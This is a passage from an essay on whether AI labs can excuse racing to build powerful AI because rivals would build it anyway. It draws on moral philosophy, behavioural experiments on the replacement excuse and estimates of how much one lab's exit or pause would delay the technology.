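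The view is also hard to maintain when the possible harm is very large. If a lab's careless replacement would raise the risk of extinction from 10% to 11%, the extra percentage point means 80 million deaths on average. Few people would tell the lab to stop just to avoid doing the harm itself. Most defenders of the distinction allow exceptions when enough lives are at stake, as Williams did for Jim. But a lab that relies on such an exception is arguing that it would prevent something worse, and it would need evidence for that. This is a different argument from saying that the same thing would happen anyway.

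### Taking part in other people's wrongs

In *Complicity* (2000), the philosopher Christopher Kutz began with the Allied bombing of Dresden in February 1945. More than a thousand bombers took part and about 25,000 people died. The city would still have burned if one crew had stayed at home. Kutz thought each airman was nevertheless accountable for the destruction, because he had intentionally done his part in a joint project. In his view, people who choose to take part in what a group does are answerable for it, whether or not their own part changed the result.

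This explains well why an employee cannot escape responsibility by pointing to the thousands of others who work on the same model, but it is less useful for rival companies. OpenAI and Anthropic do not share a goal, and each would be glad to see the other fail. Kutz recognized that harms without a shared project, such as pollution from millions of cars, are harder to fit into his account, and he gave weaker reasons for holding drivers responsible. The labs fall somewhere between a bomber crew and these drivers. They have no joint plan, but they watch one another closely, hire one another's staff and know that their competition makes it harder for any of them to slow down.

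In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora, a doctor who had worked for Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin judge how much blame an accomplice deserves by how bad the main wrong was, how freely and knowingly she contributed, how important her contribution was, and whether she shared the wrongdoer's purpose. If she was easy to replace, her contribution can be less important and she can deserve less blame, but she is still complicit. Lepora and Goodin accept that complicity is sometimes the right choice overall.

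One of the main examples is the refugee camps set up in Zaire after the Rwandan genocide of 1994. Many of the killers had fled there among the refugees, and they controlled the camps and took a share of the food. The French section of Médecins Sans Frontières left late that year because it did not want to support the killers. Other aid groups stayed, so food kept reaching both the refugees and the killers. Reasonable people still disagree about which groups were right, but those that stayed were feeding hungry people, and the harm was an unwanted result. A lab can claim the same excuse for accidents and misuse, but it is harder to claim for the displacement of work if the lab's stated goal is to build systems that outperform people at most of their jobs.

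### Dirty hands

A lab leader might admit all this and still say that somebody has to do the unpleasant thing. Political philosophers call this the problem of dirty hands, after a 1948 play by Jean-Paul Sartre. In a 1973 essay, Michael Walzer described a politician who orders the torture of a captured rebel because the man may know where bombs are hidden in apartment buildings. Walzer thought the politician might be right to give the order and still be guilty of a moral crime. A good politician would know this and show it by feeling guilty and accepting a penalty.

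Some critics find this incoherent, because if the order was the right choice, the politician seems to have reason to feel regret but not guilt. A possible reply is that the tortured man still has a complaint. Similarly, someone who breaks a promise owes an apology and perhaps compensation even when breaking it was the best thing to do, and she would seem callous if she thought the good outcome had settled the matter.

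Glover worried about the opposite mistake. Alexander Solzhenitsyn had said that a person can at least refuse to let lies enter the world through him. Glover thought that, as an absolute rule, this could lead someone to keep his hands clean at other people's expense.

Dirty hands would be a demanding defense for a lab. Walzer's politician acts for citizens who elected him, and he suffers for the wrong he does. The labs' leaders hold no public office, and if their labs succeed they will be among the richest people in history. Leaders who sincerely believed they were doing a necessary wrong would presumably try to compensate the people affected, give up most of the profit and look for a way to stop. If they do none of these things, they are hard to tell apart from people who simply want to win.

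### What people do when they can be replaced

Economists have tested how people behave when they have this excuse. The best-known study, by Armin Falk and Nora Szech in 2013, gave participants in Germany a choice between €10 and the life of a healthy young mouse, after showing them a video of mice being gassed. Of the 124 people who decided alone, 57 (46%) took the money. In a market version, a buyer and a seller bargained over €20, and the mouse died if they made a deal. Of 36 sellers, 26 (72%) agreed to €10 or less at least once in ten rounds. *Researchers present causal evidence on how markets affect moral values* (2013) reported the finding as evidence that markets erode people's moral standards.

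The study is weak evidence about replacement, because in the two-person market either trader could have saved the mouse by refusing. It also compared a single decision made alone with ten rounds of bargaining in a market. In *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values*, Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020) tested the effects of markets and repetition separately. Their 404 decision makers in Zurich could take up to 20 Swiss francs or let the experimenters pay 60 francs for an operation on a leprosy patient in India. When people decided once, 41% of those who chose alone and 42% of those in a market would give up the donation for 10 francs or less. Over ten rounds the figures rose to 69% and 75%, and the gap between the two groups was small enough to be due to chance. Repetition increased selfish choices, partly because the researchers counted each person's most selfish choice and ten rounds gave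 people ten chances to make one.

Falk and colleagues tested the excuse directly by putting 128 people into groups of eight, with eight mice per group. Each person chose privately whether to take €10, and if anyone did, all eight mice died. In these groups, 59% took the money, a higher share than in the comparison group. The comparison group's results match those of the 2013 study exactly, so it was probably the same 124 people, and the two studies are not fully independent. A second experiment with new participants replaced the mice with donations to a charity for children with cancer. The effect was larger in that experiment, and larger still when people chose in turn and could see earlier choices.

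| What was at stake | Took the money when deciding alone | Took the money in a group of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Mice | 46.0% of 124 | 58.6% of 128 |
| Charity, everyone choosing at once | 39.7% of 121 | 58.3% of 120 |
| Charity, choosing in turn | 39.7% of 121 | 72.1% of 240 |

The effect on outcomes was much greater than the effect on individuals. Every mouse in the group version died, though about four in ten participants had given up €10 to save them. When people chose in turn, only 2 of 30 groups preserved the donation, and once one person had destroyed it, about 95% of those who followed took the money. Of those who had to choose first, 43% took the money in the first round and 77% in the second, after most of them had seen their sacrifice wasted or had taken the money themselves.

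Many participants overestimated their power to save the mice. With 59% taking the money, the chance that all seven other members of a group would refuse was about 0.2%, yet roughly half the participants put it above 10%. They therefore had a better factual case for the excuse than they realized. Among people who were certain that their choice could not save the mice, 18% still refused the money.

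Whether a harm would have happened "anyway" depends on which alternative people have in mind. The mice were surplus animals from research laboratories, which would have gassed all of them if the experiment had not taken place. Participants learned this only afterward. Compared with a world without the experiment, someone who took the money killed no additional mouse. But someone who chose alone and took the money still turned down a real chance to save one.

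### Can a clear norm weaken the excuse?

Björn Bartling and Yagiz Özdemir studied what they call the "replacement excuse", in which a person acts selfishly because a competitor would otherwise take the opportunity. An early version of their study, *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2017), reported that people did not use the excuse when a social norm marked the selfish act as immoral. It also found that where no such norm existed, people were more inclined to act selfishly if someone else could do so in their place. The published version of the same title (Bartling and Özdemir, 2023) more cautiously describes the data as consistent with the possibility that a clear norm limits the excuse.

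A later experiment gives less reason for hope. *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets* (Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman, 2024) describes markets with five buyers and five sellers in which each trade canceled a €1.50 donation to UNICEF for measles vaccines. In some markets each trader could make only a limited number of trades, so holding back prevented some of the harm. In another, any trader could supply the whole market, so nobody could prevent anything alone. When a trade would bring only a tiny gain, 16% or 32% of traders in the limited markets tried to make it, depending on the limit. Where traders were fully replaceable, 83% did, although people in all the markets considered trading about equally inappropriate.

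Ziegler and colleagues also found that traders became more active when they learned that many people had traded in an earlier session. Disapproval alone may therefore do little to deter trading in a market where everyone can see others trading, and a norm may need enforcement, or at least some sign that others are following it.

The excuse also works outside the laboratory, even when people have never met those who might replace them. Danzer and Holzmann (2025), in *Excuse My Behavior*, asked 2,369 German adults to choose between cheaper products and ones with lower carbon emissions. For some of them, the choice affected real money or a climate donation. Preliminary results show that people chose the dirtier option more often after reading that someone else might buy it if they didn't, especially for travel and clothing. They would also give up less money to avoid the emissions. Danzer and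 Holzmann point out that the excuse is easy to refute, since airlines and shops would eventually supply less if demand fell. In follow-up work, Holzmann (2026) found that telling consumers they were replaceable reduced support for a carbon price by five percentage points, though only when the revenue would go into the general state budget. If that holds more widely, the excuse could weaken support for rules that would make it unnecessary.

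Observers give the excuse some weight too. Wu and Gerstenberg (2024), in *If not me, then who*, found that people hold someone more responsible for an outcome when that person would have been hard to replace.

These experiments can't settle whether the excuse is a good one. A consequentialist could say that the people who took €10 understood their situation correctly, and Williams could say that they gave in to temptation, but both would expect the same figures. When researchers asked about norms, they paid participants for guessing what most others would say, so the answers show what people believe others find acceptable. A majority can be wrong about that, or about morality itself. The participants were also mostly students deciding about small sums, while the head of a lab has far more money at stake and more time to think. The experiments do show that people who would behave decently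 alone often stop doing so when they believe others won't behave decently, and that this can produce an outcome most of them dislike.

### When the excuse is stronger or weaker

The strength of this excuse depends largely on how certain and how quick the replacement would be. A lab that an equally careful rival would replace within a week has a far better case than one whose exit might delay the technology by a year. Even the first lab's case is strong only for people who judge an act solely by the difference it makes to the outcome. For people who also care about who does the harm, easy replacement at most reduces the lab's blame.

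The defense is stronger if a competitor that took the lab's place would do more harm, because the lab can then claim to prevent that harm. In 2016 Boris Johnson, then British foreign secretary, argued that if Britain stopped selling arms to Saudi Arabia, other Western countries would supply them with fewer scruples. Such a claim may be true, but every seller has a motive to believe it about competitors, so people should ask for evidence from someone who isn't a seller.

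The excuse that others would build these systems anyway is weaker for anyone who helped create those other developers, as some of the labs' founders did, because they are partly responsible for the competition they cite. A newcomer who had no part in starting the race has a somewhat better excuse.

The seriousness of the harm matters as well. A lab that merely takes customers from another company in fair competition may not need an excuse, but if it exposes people to a serious risk of death without their consent, the fact that others would do the same is a poor answer to them. Desperation excuses George a little, because he had children to feed, but a company with billions of dollars could sell something less dangerous.

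The excuse that rivals would build the systems anyway is more believable from a lab that spends money and political influence on getting them to stop too, and hardly believable from one that opposes every proposal for a joint halt.

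## How much would change if one lab stopped?

The strength of the replacement excuse depends on how long one lab's exit would delay powerful AI, and lab leaders rarely give a figure. No leading lab has closed over the dangers of AI, so the evidence is indirect. It comes from measurements of how far apart the labs are, forecasting models, and a few cases where a lab finished a model but held it back.

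### How far apart the labs are

Amodei estimated in November 2026 that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He was announcing that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model to improve security and alignment. (Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text.)

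Outside measurements roughly agree with him about China. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one capability score, reported at the start of 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. In May, the U.S. government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind. Epoch also found in October 2025 that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average. That lag is shorter than the Chinese one partly because the open-weight group includes American models such as Meta's Llama.

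The gap between American labs used to be wider. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and no rival clearly matched it until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus about a year later. In September 2024, OpenAI previewed o1, the first widely used model trained to reason at length before answering. The Chinese lab DeepSeek released a comparable model only four months later.

These comparisons cover only public models. A lab may have a much better model it hasn't released, so the true gaps could be larger or smaller than the published ones. A lead measured in months also doesn't show how quickly each side can advance. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American lead at a few months in research but about nine to one in computing power. He estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, which might let it do research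 1.9 times as fast. He also warns that the lead means little if China can steal the models or distill them by training its own models on their answers.

By these figures, other American labs would probably still be ahead of China if Anthropic stopped building AI. This weakens Amodei's warning in September that not building AI could simply place it "in the hands of authoritarian powers".

### Why a three-month lead is not a three-month delay

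If a lab with a three-month lead stopped, the resulting delay to AI could be very different from three months, as a made-up example shows. Suppose the leading lab closes when it is 12 months from some dangerous milestone. Its closest rival is three months behind, so the rival has 15 months of work left at the leader's pace.

| How the rival works after the exit | Time until the milestone | Delay |
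|---|---|---|
| At the leader's old pace | 15 months | 3 months |
| A third slower, with nobody to copy | 22.5 months | 10.5 months |
| A third faster, with the leader's staff and chips | 11.25 months | None (three weeks early) |
| With both changes | About 17 months | About 5 months |

If the lab that closed had been in second place, its closure would cause no direct delay and would have only indirect effects.

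There is good evidence that followers copy. DeepSeek, for example, quickly released a rival to OpenAI's o1. OpenAI had hidden most of the model's reasoning from users, but o1's release showed everyone that the approach worked and was worth a great deal of money. Anthropic also acts as if its knowledge would help rivals. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it "could accelerate other AI developers".

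Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that if American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would slow down too, because they would have weaker models to distill and worse methods to steal. A gap of 6 to 12 months is therefore a poor guide to how soon China would overtake the US if American companies slowed down.

However, if one lab stopped, its staff and chips could go to other developers, which would reduce the effect of stopping. Inflection, a start-up that Mustafa Suleyman co-founded, raised $1.3 billion in 2023 to build frontier models. In March 2024 Microsoft hired Suleyman and most of his employees, who continued their work there. Anthropic rents much of its computing power from Amazon and Google. If Anthropic stopped renting the chips, Amazon could rent them to another developer and Google could use its own for Gemini.

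An equation discussed in Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, gives an idea of how much this could matter. It says that progress in AI software is proportional to

(research labor)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45

If one of four equal labs closed and the other three divided its people and chips equally, each would have a third more of both and would progress a third faster, as in the table. If they got only the chips, they would progress about 14% faster, and if they got only the people, about 17%. These figures are probably too high, because merged teams get in each other's way and some people who left for reasons of conscience wouldn't join a rival. If the lab instead stayed open but stopped training stronger models, keeping its staff on safety research and using its chips to serve customers, its rivals would gain much less.

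An exit would also change rivals' incentives. A company with a competitor three weeks behind has a reason to cut its safety testing short, and that reason weakens if the competitor leaves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic's racing induces others to race. If that is right, leaving would remove some of the pressure, but nobody has measured how much.

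The effect on governments is the hardest to predict and could be the largest. Amodei points out that after Anthropic committed on its own to give outside evaluators access similar to its employees', a White House accord recommended similar steps for the whole industry. The accord might have recommended them anyway. If a company gave up hundreds of billions of dollars because it thought its product could kill everyone, that would be far more striking evidence of danger than an essay. But governments could draw the wrong lesson and invest more in AI. When Anthropic called in June 2026 for the world to have the option of a pause, one market analyst thought such statements would encourage every country to invest in the technology.

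A case from retail suggests that an exit can matter even when customers have plenty of alternatives. In 2014 the American pharmacy chain CVS stopped selling tobacco, which had brought in about $2 billion a year. Smokers could still buy cigarettes at gas stations. Jennifer Polinski and colleagues, several of whom worked for CVS, reported in 2017 that households that had bought cigarettes only at CVS were 38% more likely than other smoking households to stop buying them. Many smokers want to quit, though, while few of Anthropic's business customers want to stop using AI.

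### What the forecasting models say

The most detailed estimates come from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress. Its researchers published them on December 1, 2026, the day after Amodei described what Anthropic was doing to slow down. They modeled only steps much smaller than a lab's exit, but their estimates give some idea of how a delay at one company affects when dangerous AI arrives.

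Anthropic moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. It also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants a law that would impose a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, on all frontier companies.

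Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates the effect on two milestones: the full automation of AI research and an AI model that can automate nearly all white-collar work. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, use a model from Lifland's group to estimate the effect on superintelligence.

| Step | Who would have to follow it | AI research fully automated | Nearly all office work automated | Superintelligence |
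|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Anthropic only | 2–3 days later* | 2–3 days later* | No estimate |
| 14-day wait after every new model | Anthropic only, so far | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60- to 90-day wait after every new model | All U.S. frontier labs, if it became law | About 2 months later | 3.5–5 months later | 126 days later (for 60 days) |

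*Lifland gives this as a single figure for "dangerous capabilities".

The six-week delay has little effect in the model because Anthropic's research continues during it. Staff can still run experiments and improve existing models, and they will have better methods when the big training run starts. Lifland thinks the true effect is slightly larger than 2 to 3 days. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. Both could be right, since a delay can set a company back weeks against its rivals while hardly changing when the world gets a dangerous model.

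A wait of only 14 days does more because it recurs with every new model, and each model helps to build the next. But it still slows development only a little. Gould and Bostock explain that researchers carry on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, and none of these waits comes close to that. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the company to a driver near the Grand Canyon in thick fog who slows from 90 kilometers an hour to 85.

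The figures for waiting periods rest on generous assumptions. Lifland assumes that the longer wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, although companies might try to exempt minor updates. He assumes that the 14-day wait lasts throughout the "takeoff", the period when AI is rapidly speeding up its own development, but Anthropic has promised only an experiment.

The delay also depends on which labs wait. Lifland's example of the longer wait involves a leading American lab and a Chinese one, so his estimates are best read as the delay to the leading lab. If Anthropic led and waited alone, the delay to the world could be no longer than the time its closest rival needed to pass it. The world might still get the full four-week delay if that rival were three months behind, but only about a week if the rival were one week behind, unless the rival had depended on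 copying Anthropic.

All the numbers are medians of very wide ranges, and they come from one model. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, explain that the model originally used the length of the software tasks AI could complete to predict when AI would take over coding. They admit that this method had "huge weaknesses", because nobody knows what length of task would be enough. They now prefer to estimate how much AI speeds up engineers at the labs, and to extend that trend until a lab would rather fire its human programmers than give up AI for coding. This is an improvement, but it still extends a trend well beyond anything observed. The group also wants a much bigger slowdown than Amodei does, and low estimates for his measures help its case. Gould and Bostock's results are a useful check on the arithmetic, but not on the model's assumptions.

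Joint limits would do much more than one lab stopping. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies spend at most 15% of their computing power on making models more capable. They roughly estimate that this cap, if it started in January 2027, would delay an "intelligence explosion" by a year. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026), by members of the same group, suggests combining a cap, which would slow research immediately, with a waiting period, which would help more later.

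A complete exit by one lab should matter more than a two-week wait, because the lab's own research would stop too. If rivals copy much of their work from the lab, and it keeps its staff and chips away from them, a delay of several months is plausible. If rivals quickly take over its staff and chips, the delay could be close to zero. The evidence is too thin to choose a figure within that range, but it gives little support to a lab leader who is sure that stopping would change nothing.

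### What four weeks would be worth

A four-week delay would be minor in the history of a technology, but it would give someone whose job ends when the technology arrives another four weeks of work.

Suppose that AI will eventually cost 10 million American office workers their jobs, and that each of them earns $1,200 a week, which is close to the median for full-time workers. Suppose also that a four-week delay in the technology makes every one of these losses happen four weeks later, and that none of the workers would have found other work in that time. The calculation is then

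10 million workers × 4 weeks × $1,200 = $48 billion

Each worker would receive another $4,800. Together they would receive $48 billion, about 137 times the $350 million that Anthropic has committed to research and fellowships on AI's economic effects. If rivals made up three-quarters of the delay, leaving one week, the workers would still receive $12 billion. Even a delay of two and a half days, the middle of Lifland's estimate for the postponed training run, would be worth about $4 billion to them.

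The result depends on employers adopting the technology on the same schedule, just four weeks later. If many firms are slow to adopt AI for their own reasons, releasing the models a few weeks later might not change when those firms lay people off. The $48 billion is also only the gain to workers, and some of it would come at the expense of employers and their customers, who would wait four weeks longer for cheaper services.

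The same arithmetic can count against a delay. If treatments that would prevent 1% of the world's 170,000 daily deaths also came four weeks later, about 48,000 more people would die.

### Two chatbots that stayed indoors

Google announced LaMDA, a capable conversational model, in May 2021 but did not offer it to the public as a general chatbot, partly because the company worried about false or offensive answers and damage to its reputation. Two of LaMDA's main developers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, left Google that year and founded Character.AI.

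Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but used it for safety research instead of releasing it, because the company did not want to add to the excitement about AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and a million people signed up within five days. Microsoft put a chatbot into its Bing search engine in February 2023. In March, Google opened its chatbot Bard to the public, Anthropic released Claude, and the Chinese company Baidu presented Ernie Bot.

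One lab's restraint can sometimes slow the whole industry, though it made little difference in Anthropic's case, because someone else released a chatbot within months. About 18 months passed between Google's announcement of LaMDA and the release of ChatGPT, and the public race did not begin in that time. If Google had released a good chatbot in 2021, investors and rivals might well have rushed in sooner. The events of early 2023 also support this view, since they show that one company's decision to release a product can speed up the whole industry by months.

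Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in *The Atlantic* in 2023 that OpenAI's leaders rushed to release ChatGPT partly because they had heard that Anthropic was developing a chatbot. So Anthropic may have provoked the release it hoped to avoid, even though it kept its own model private. A lab that wants to calm its rivals would have to convince them that it is holding back, which it can't do if it keeps that decision secret.

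Neither company had stopped its research. Google announced PaLM, a much larger language model, in April 2022, and Anthropic kept training. These cases are therefore better evidence of what happens when a lab withholds a product than of what would happen if it stopped building models.

### Claude Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic again withheld a model, this time because it was very good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The company gave Claude Mythos Preview only to about 50 organizations, mostly technology companies and others that maintain important software, so that they could repair the flaws before attackers had similar tools.

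Rivals caught up within weeks. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to its customers before the end of April, and the UK's AI Security Institute found that it did about as well as Mythos Preview on the institute's hacking tests. OpenAI must have started training it long before Anthropic's announcement, so the two labs reached this level at nearly the same time rather than one copying the other. This is the best recent evidence that little changes when one lab holds back.

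But a few weeks can be useful if people know what to do with them. Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious flaws in its first tests, according to *罕见！“AI巨头”呼吁全球暂停AI开发，警告模型正逐步具备“自我升级”能力*, a June 2026 report by 龙 for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. Users of similar models could not exploit any flaw that an organization repaired before those models went on sale. According to the same report, critics saw the limited release as marketing because it let Anthropic boast of the model's power while refusing to sell it. That may be partly true, but the early access would have helped defenders whatever the motive.

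Limiting the release did not slow Anthropic's own research either. Its employees used Mythos Preview at work, and in an internal survey they estimated that it let them produce about four times as much as they would with no AI tools. They were using the model to help build its successors while the company limited its release because it was dangerous. This is why the AI Futures Project focuses more on when a lab may use a new model for research than on when it may sell it.

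The announcement also changed what governments believed. Amodei wrote in June that Mythos Preview had put it "beyond doubt" that AI models matter to national strategy. Officials who accept that may regulate AI more strictly or try harder to win the race.

### Could other researchers do the same work?

The effect of one lab stopping also depends on how easily individual researchers can be replaced. If a few people are responsible for most breakthroughs, a lab that persuaded them to stop would delay AI even if its rivals hired everyone else.

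The history of language models offers evidence for both sides. In June 2018, Alec Radford and three colleagues at OpenAI published the first GPT, which learned to predict text from thousands of books and then needed only a little further training for particular tasks. Without Radford, somebody would almost certainly have trained a similar model within months. Jeremy Howard and Sebastian Ruder had published a similar method that January, a team at the Allen Institute for AI did so in February, and Google followed with BERT in October. Some people in AI safety nevertheless think progress would look very different if Radford had chosen another project, because few researchers expected so much from this approach.

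Other labs might not have spent as much money as OpenAI did on making language models bigger. GPT-3, released in 2020, was more than a hundred times the size of GPT-2. Other developers took about a year to publish models on the same scale, and they had already seen that GPT-3 worked. OpenAI's rare contribution may have been its willingness to make an expensive bet, which depended on executives and investors as well as researchers.

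In a 2019 paper, the economist Pierre Azoulay and colleagues studied the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active. After the deaths, the scientists' collaborators published less in those fields, while outsiders published about 8% more and made up for the loss within about five years. The outsiders' papers were also unusually likely to be highly cited. This suggests that a field can replace even its leading scientists, though five years would be a very long delay in AI. It also suggests that some leading scientists keep newcomers away, so a famous researcher's exit might make room for different ideas.

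A researcher can be worth a great deal to one lab in a race even if her exit would barely delay the technology, so the labs' spending doesn't show that such people are hard to replace. In 2024 Google agreed to pay a reported $2.7 billion in a deal that licensed Character.AI's technology and brought back Noam Shazeer, one of the eight inventors of the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. A company will pay a fortune for someone who puts it three months ahead of a competitor, even if the world would have had the same idea three months later.

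AI may now be making most individual researchers easier to replace. Anthropic's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. METR attributed 80% of the past year's acceleration in the company's research to AI. Tadepalli puts AI's share below half and attributes much of the acceleration to additional computing power. On either account, progress depends less than it used to on how many people a lab employs. People who choose which experiments to run may still be scarce, but a rival could gain a good deal by renting the chips of a lab that shut down, even if it hired none of the lab's staff.

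## Does a more careful lab do good by joining the race?

If one lab's exit would delay powerful AI by only a few weeks or months, its leaders can argue that who builds the technology matters more than when it is built. A developer that tests its models thoroughly and holds back the dangerous ones should be less likely to cause a catastrophe than one that doesn't. A careful lab might therefore lower the total risk by competing, even though it builds the same dangerous technology as its rivals. The argument fails if the lab is no more careful than its rivals, or if its presence speeds them up too much.

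### The race to the top

In his November essay, Amodei thinks the danger of building AI depends on what developers do, such as how carefully they train a model, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. He rejects the comparison to rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He believes developers can make the risks very small with the right choices, and adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

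Amodei uses "race to the top" for the ways in which one careful company could make its rivals' models safer too. It can publish safety methods for others to adopt, share its analyses of the risks so that the public and governments know what to demand, and argue for laws that bind everyone. It can also compete for staff. Amodei says that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks each of them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He says he has sometimes seen a similar effect with customers.

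Mowshowitz likes this tactic but sees a flaw. Candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to praise its safety practices, so rivals may get a false impression of why people turn them down. A rival that becomes interested in a practice may also advertise it without adopting it.

Amodei admits there is "a real tension" in the strategy. A leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, but being ahead also accelerates the field. He says the race to the top still works when a company is behind, but less powerfully. Someone at Anthropic had gone further this autumn, saying "you can't do safety from second place", and Amodei later agreed that the company could have handled this better.

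### Working out the sum

Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 15% if the careful lab gets there first and 30% if a rival does. If the lab stays out, the risk is 30%. If it joins and has a one-in-three chance of being first, the risk is

1/3 × 15% + 2/3 × 30% = 25%

Suppose a more careful lab would lower the risk of catastrophe by five percentage points by joining the race. If a catastrophe would kill everyone, joining would prevent 400 million deaths on average. That gain disappears if the lab's presence also adds five points of risk by speeding up the race and leaving less time for safety work.

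How much of a speed-up would that take? If each extra year of safety work lowers the risk by a tenth, as in the earlier examples, the lab would have to bring the technology forward by about 21 months. The answer changes a good deal with the inputs:

| Assumptions | Total risk if the lab joins | Gain | Speed-up that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 25% | 5 points | 21 months |
| The lab has only a one-in-five chance of being first | 27% | 3 points | 12 months |
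| The lab's own risk is really 25% | 28.3% | 1.7 points | 6 to 7 months |
| The lab's own risk is really 30% | 30% | None | Any |
| Rivals copy its methods, which cuts their risk to 27% | 23% | 7 points | 30 months |
| Rivals copy its methods, but the lab is never first | 27% | 3 points | 12 months |

On its own figures, then, a careful lab could speed the field up by several months and still do good. The last row also implies that a lab with no hope of winning could still lower the risk if it had enough influence on the others. But a rival that skips a month of testing because it feels pressed by competition raises its own risk, even if the date AI arrives doesn't change.

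The sum also leaves out what happens after somebody wins. The second and third labs would probably launch their systems too, each with its own chance of disaster. Being first would help only if the careful lab could protect people from those later systems or shape the rules that later developers had to follow. Amodei expects well-made AI to be among the best defenses against AI that others build carelessly. That is plausible for cyberattacks, but harder to be confident about when the careless system is more capable than the defenders.

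Even if a lab is right that joining the race lowers the risk, its calculation only compares the race with and without that lab. A 25% risk of killing everyone would still mean two billion deaths on average, among people who never agreed to the risk. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is not sure whether someone may build a technology that threatens everyone because they could do it more safely than their competitors. But in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), he argues that anyone who takes on that responsibility has an even greater responsibility to change the circumstances that seem to make it necessary.

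### How careful is careful?

The lab's estimate of its own risk is the least trustworthy number in the calculation. Outsiders can roughly judge a lab's chance of being first from its models and computing power. Nobody can measure the chance that a future system causes a catastrophe, and the people estimating it chose to work at the lab and often own part of it. If three labs each believe they are half as dangerous as either of the others, at least two of them are wrong, but all three would conclude they should join.

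Anthropic says it has "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" (City AM, *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*). It was responding to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned in September after working at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Coxon said the two companies cared more about beating each other and their global competitors than about safety (Fortune, 2026). Amodei then told the television interviewer Anderson Cooper that Coxon's concerns were not mainly about Anthropic. According to So8res, Coxon rejected that description almost immediately.

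Some outside evidence suggests that Anthropic takes more care than its rivals. In July 2025 an expert panel convened by the Future of Life Institute graded seven AI companies on safety and gave Anthropic the highest grade, a C+, ahead of OpenAI with a C and Google DeepMind with a C−. No company got better than a D for its plans to keep superhuman systems under control. Even *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), which harshly criticizes that strategy, considers Anthropic's current models obviously better behaved than OpenAI's. This evidence makes the fourth row of the table look too pessimistic, but it doesn't show that Anthropic would halve the risk from a system far more capable than any that people have tested.

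Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that this disagreement depends on how hard the remaining problems are. If they mainly need competent people who care about safety, Anthropic may well be able to solve them, but if they are much harder than that, even the best available company could be inadequate. Two labs that both lack a method for controlling a superhuman system might pose nearly the same risk, even if one is much more diligent.

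### What rivals have copied

In September 2023 Anthropic published the first responsible scaling policy, a document in which a developer names dangerous abilities in advance and promises stronger safeguards before its models reach them. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. The same month, 16 companies at a summit in Seoul promised to write such policies. Anthropic probably deserves some of the credit, but not all of it, because the idea came partly from the nonprofit now called METR and governments were also pressing for it. Developers have found it harder to keep these policies than to adopt them, as Anthropic's later changes to its own policy illustrate.

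Anthropic's safeguards against biological weapons may also have influenced a competitor. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with new filters because it could not rule out that the model would help someone make such a weapon. OpenAI applied comparable safeguards to its ChatGPT agent two months later. But OpenAI had been preparing for this danger under its own framework, and both companies may have reached the same level of capability at about the same time.

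Rivals have also adopted Anthropic's technical methods, with mixed results for safety. One is "constitutional AI", which began as safety research and which Anthropic described in December 2022. A model criticizes and revises its own answers according to a written list of principles, so developers need fewer people to label bad answers. Two years later, the Chinese lab DeepSeek used a version of this method to train its V3 model, largely to get better answers to open-ended questions, and reported a clear improvement.

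Something similar happened before Anthropic existed. In 2017 Amodei, then at OpenAI, helped develop a way of training AI systems on human judgments of their behavior, to get them to do what people meant. OpenAI later used the technique to turn a text predictor into ChatGPT.

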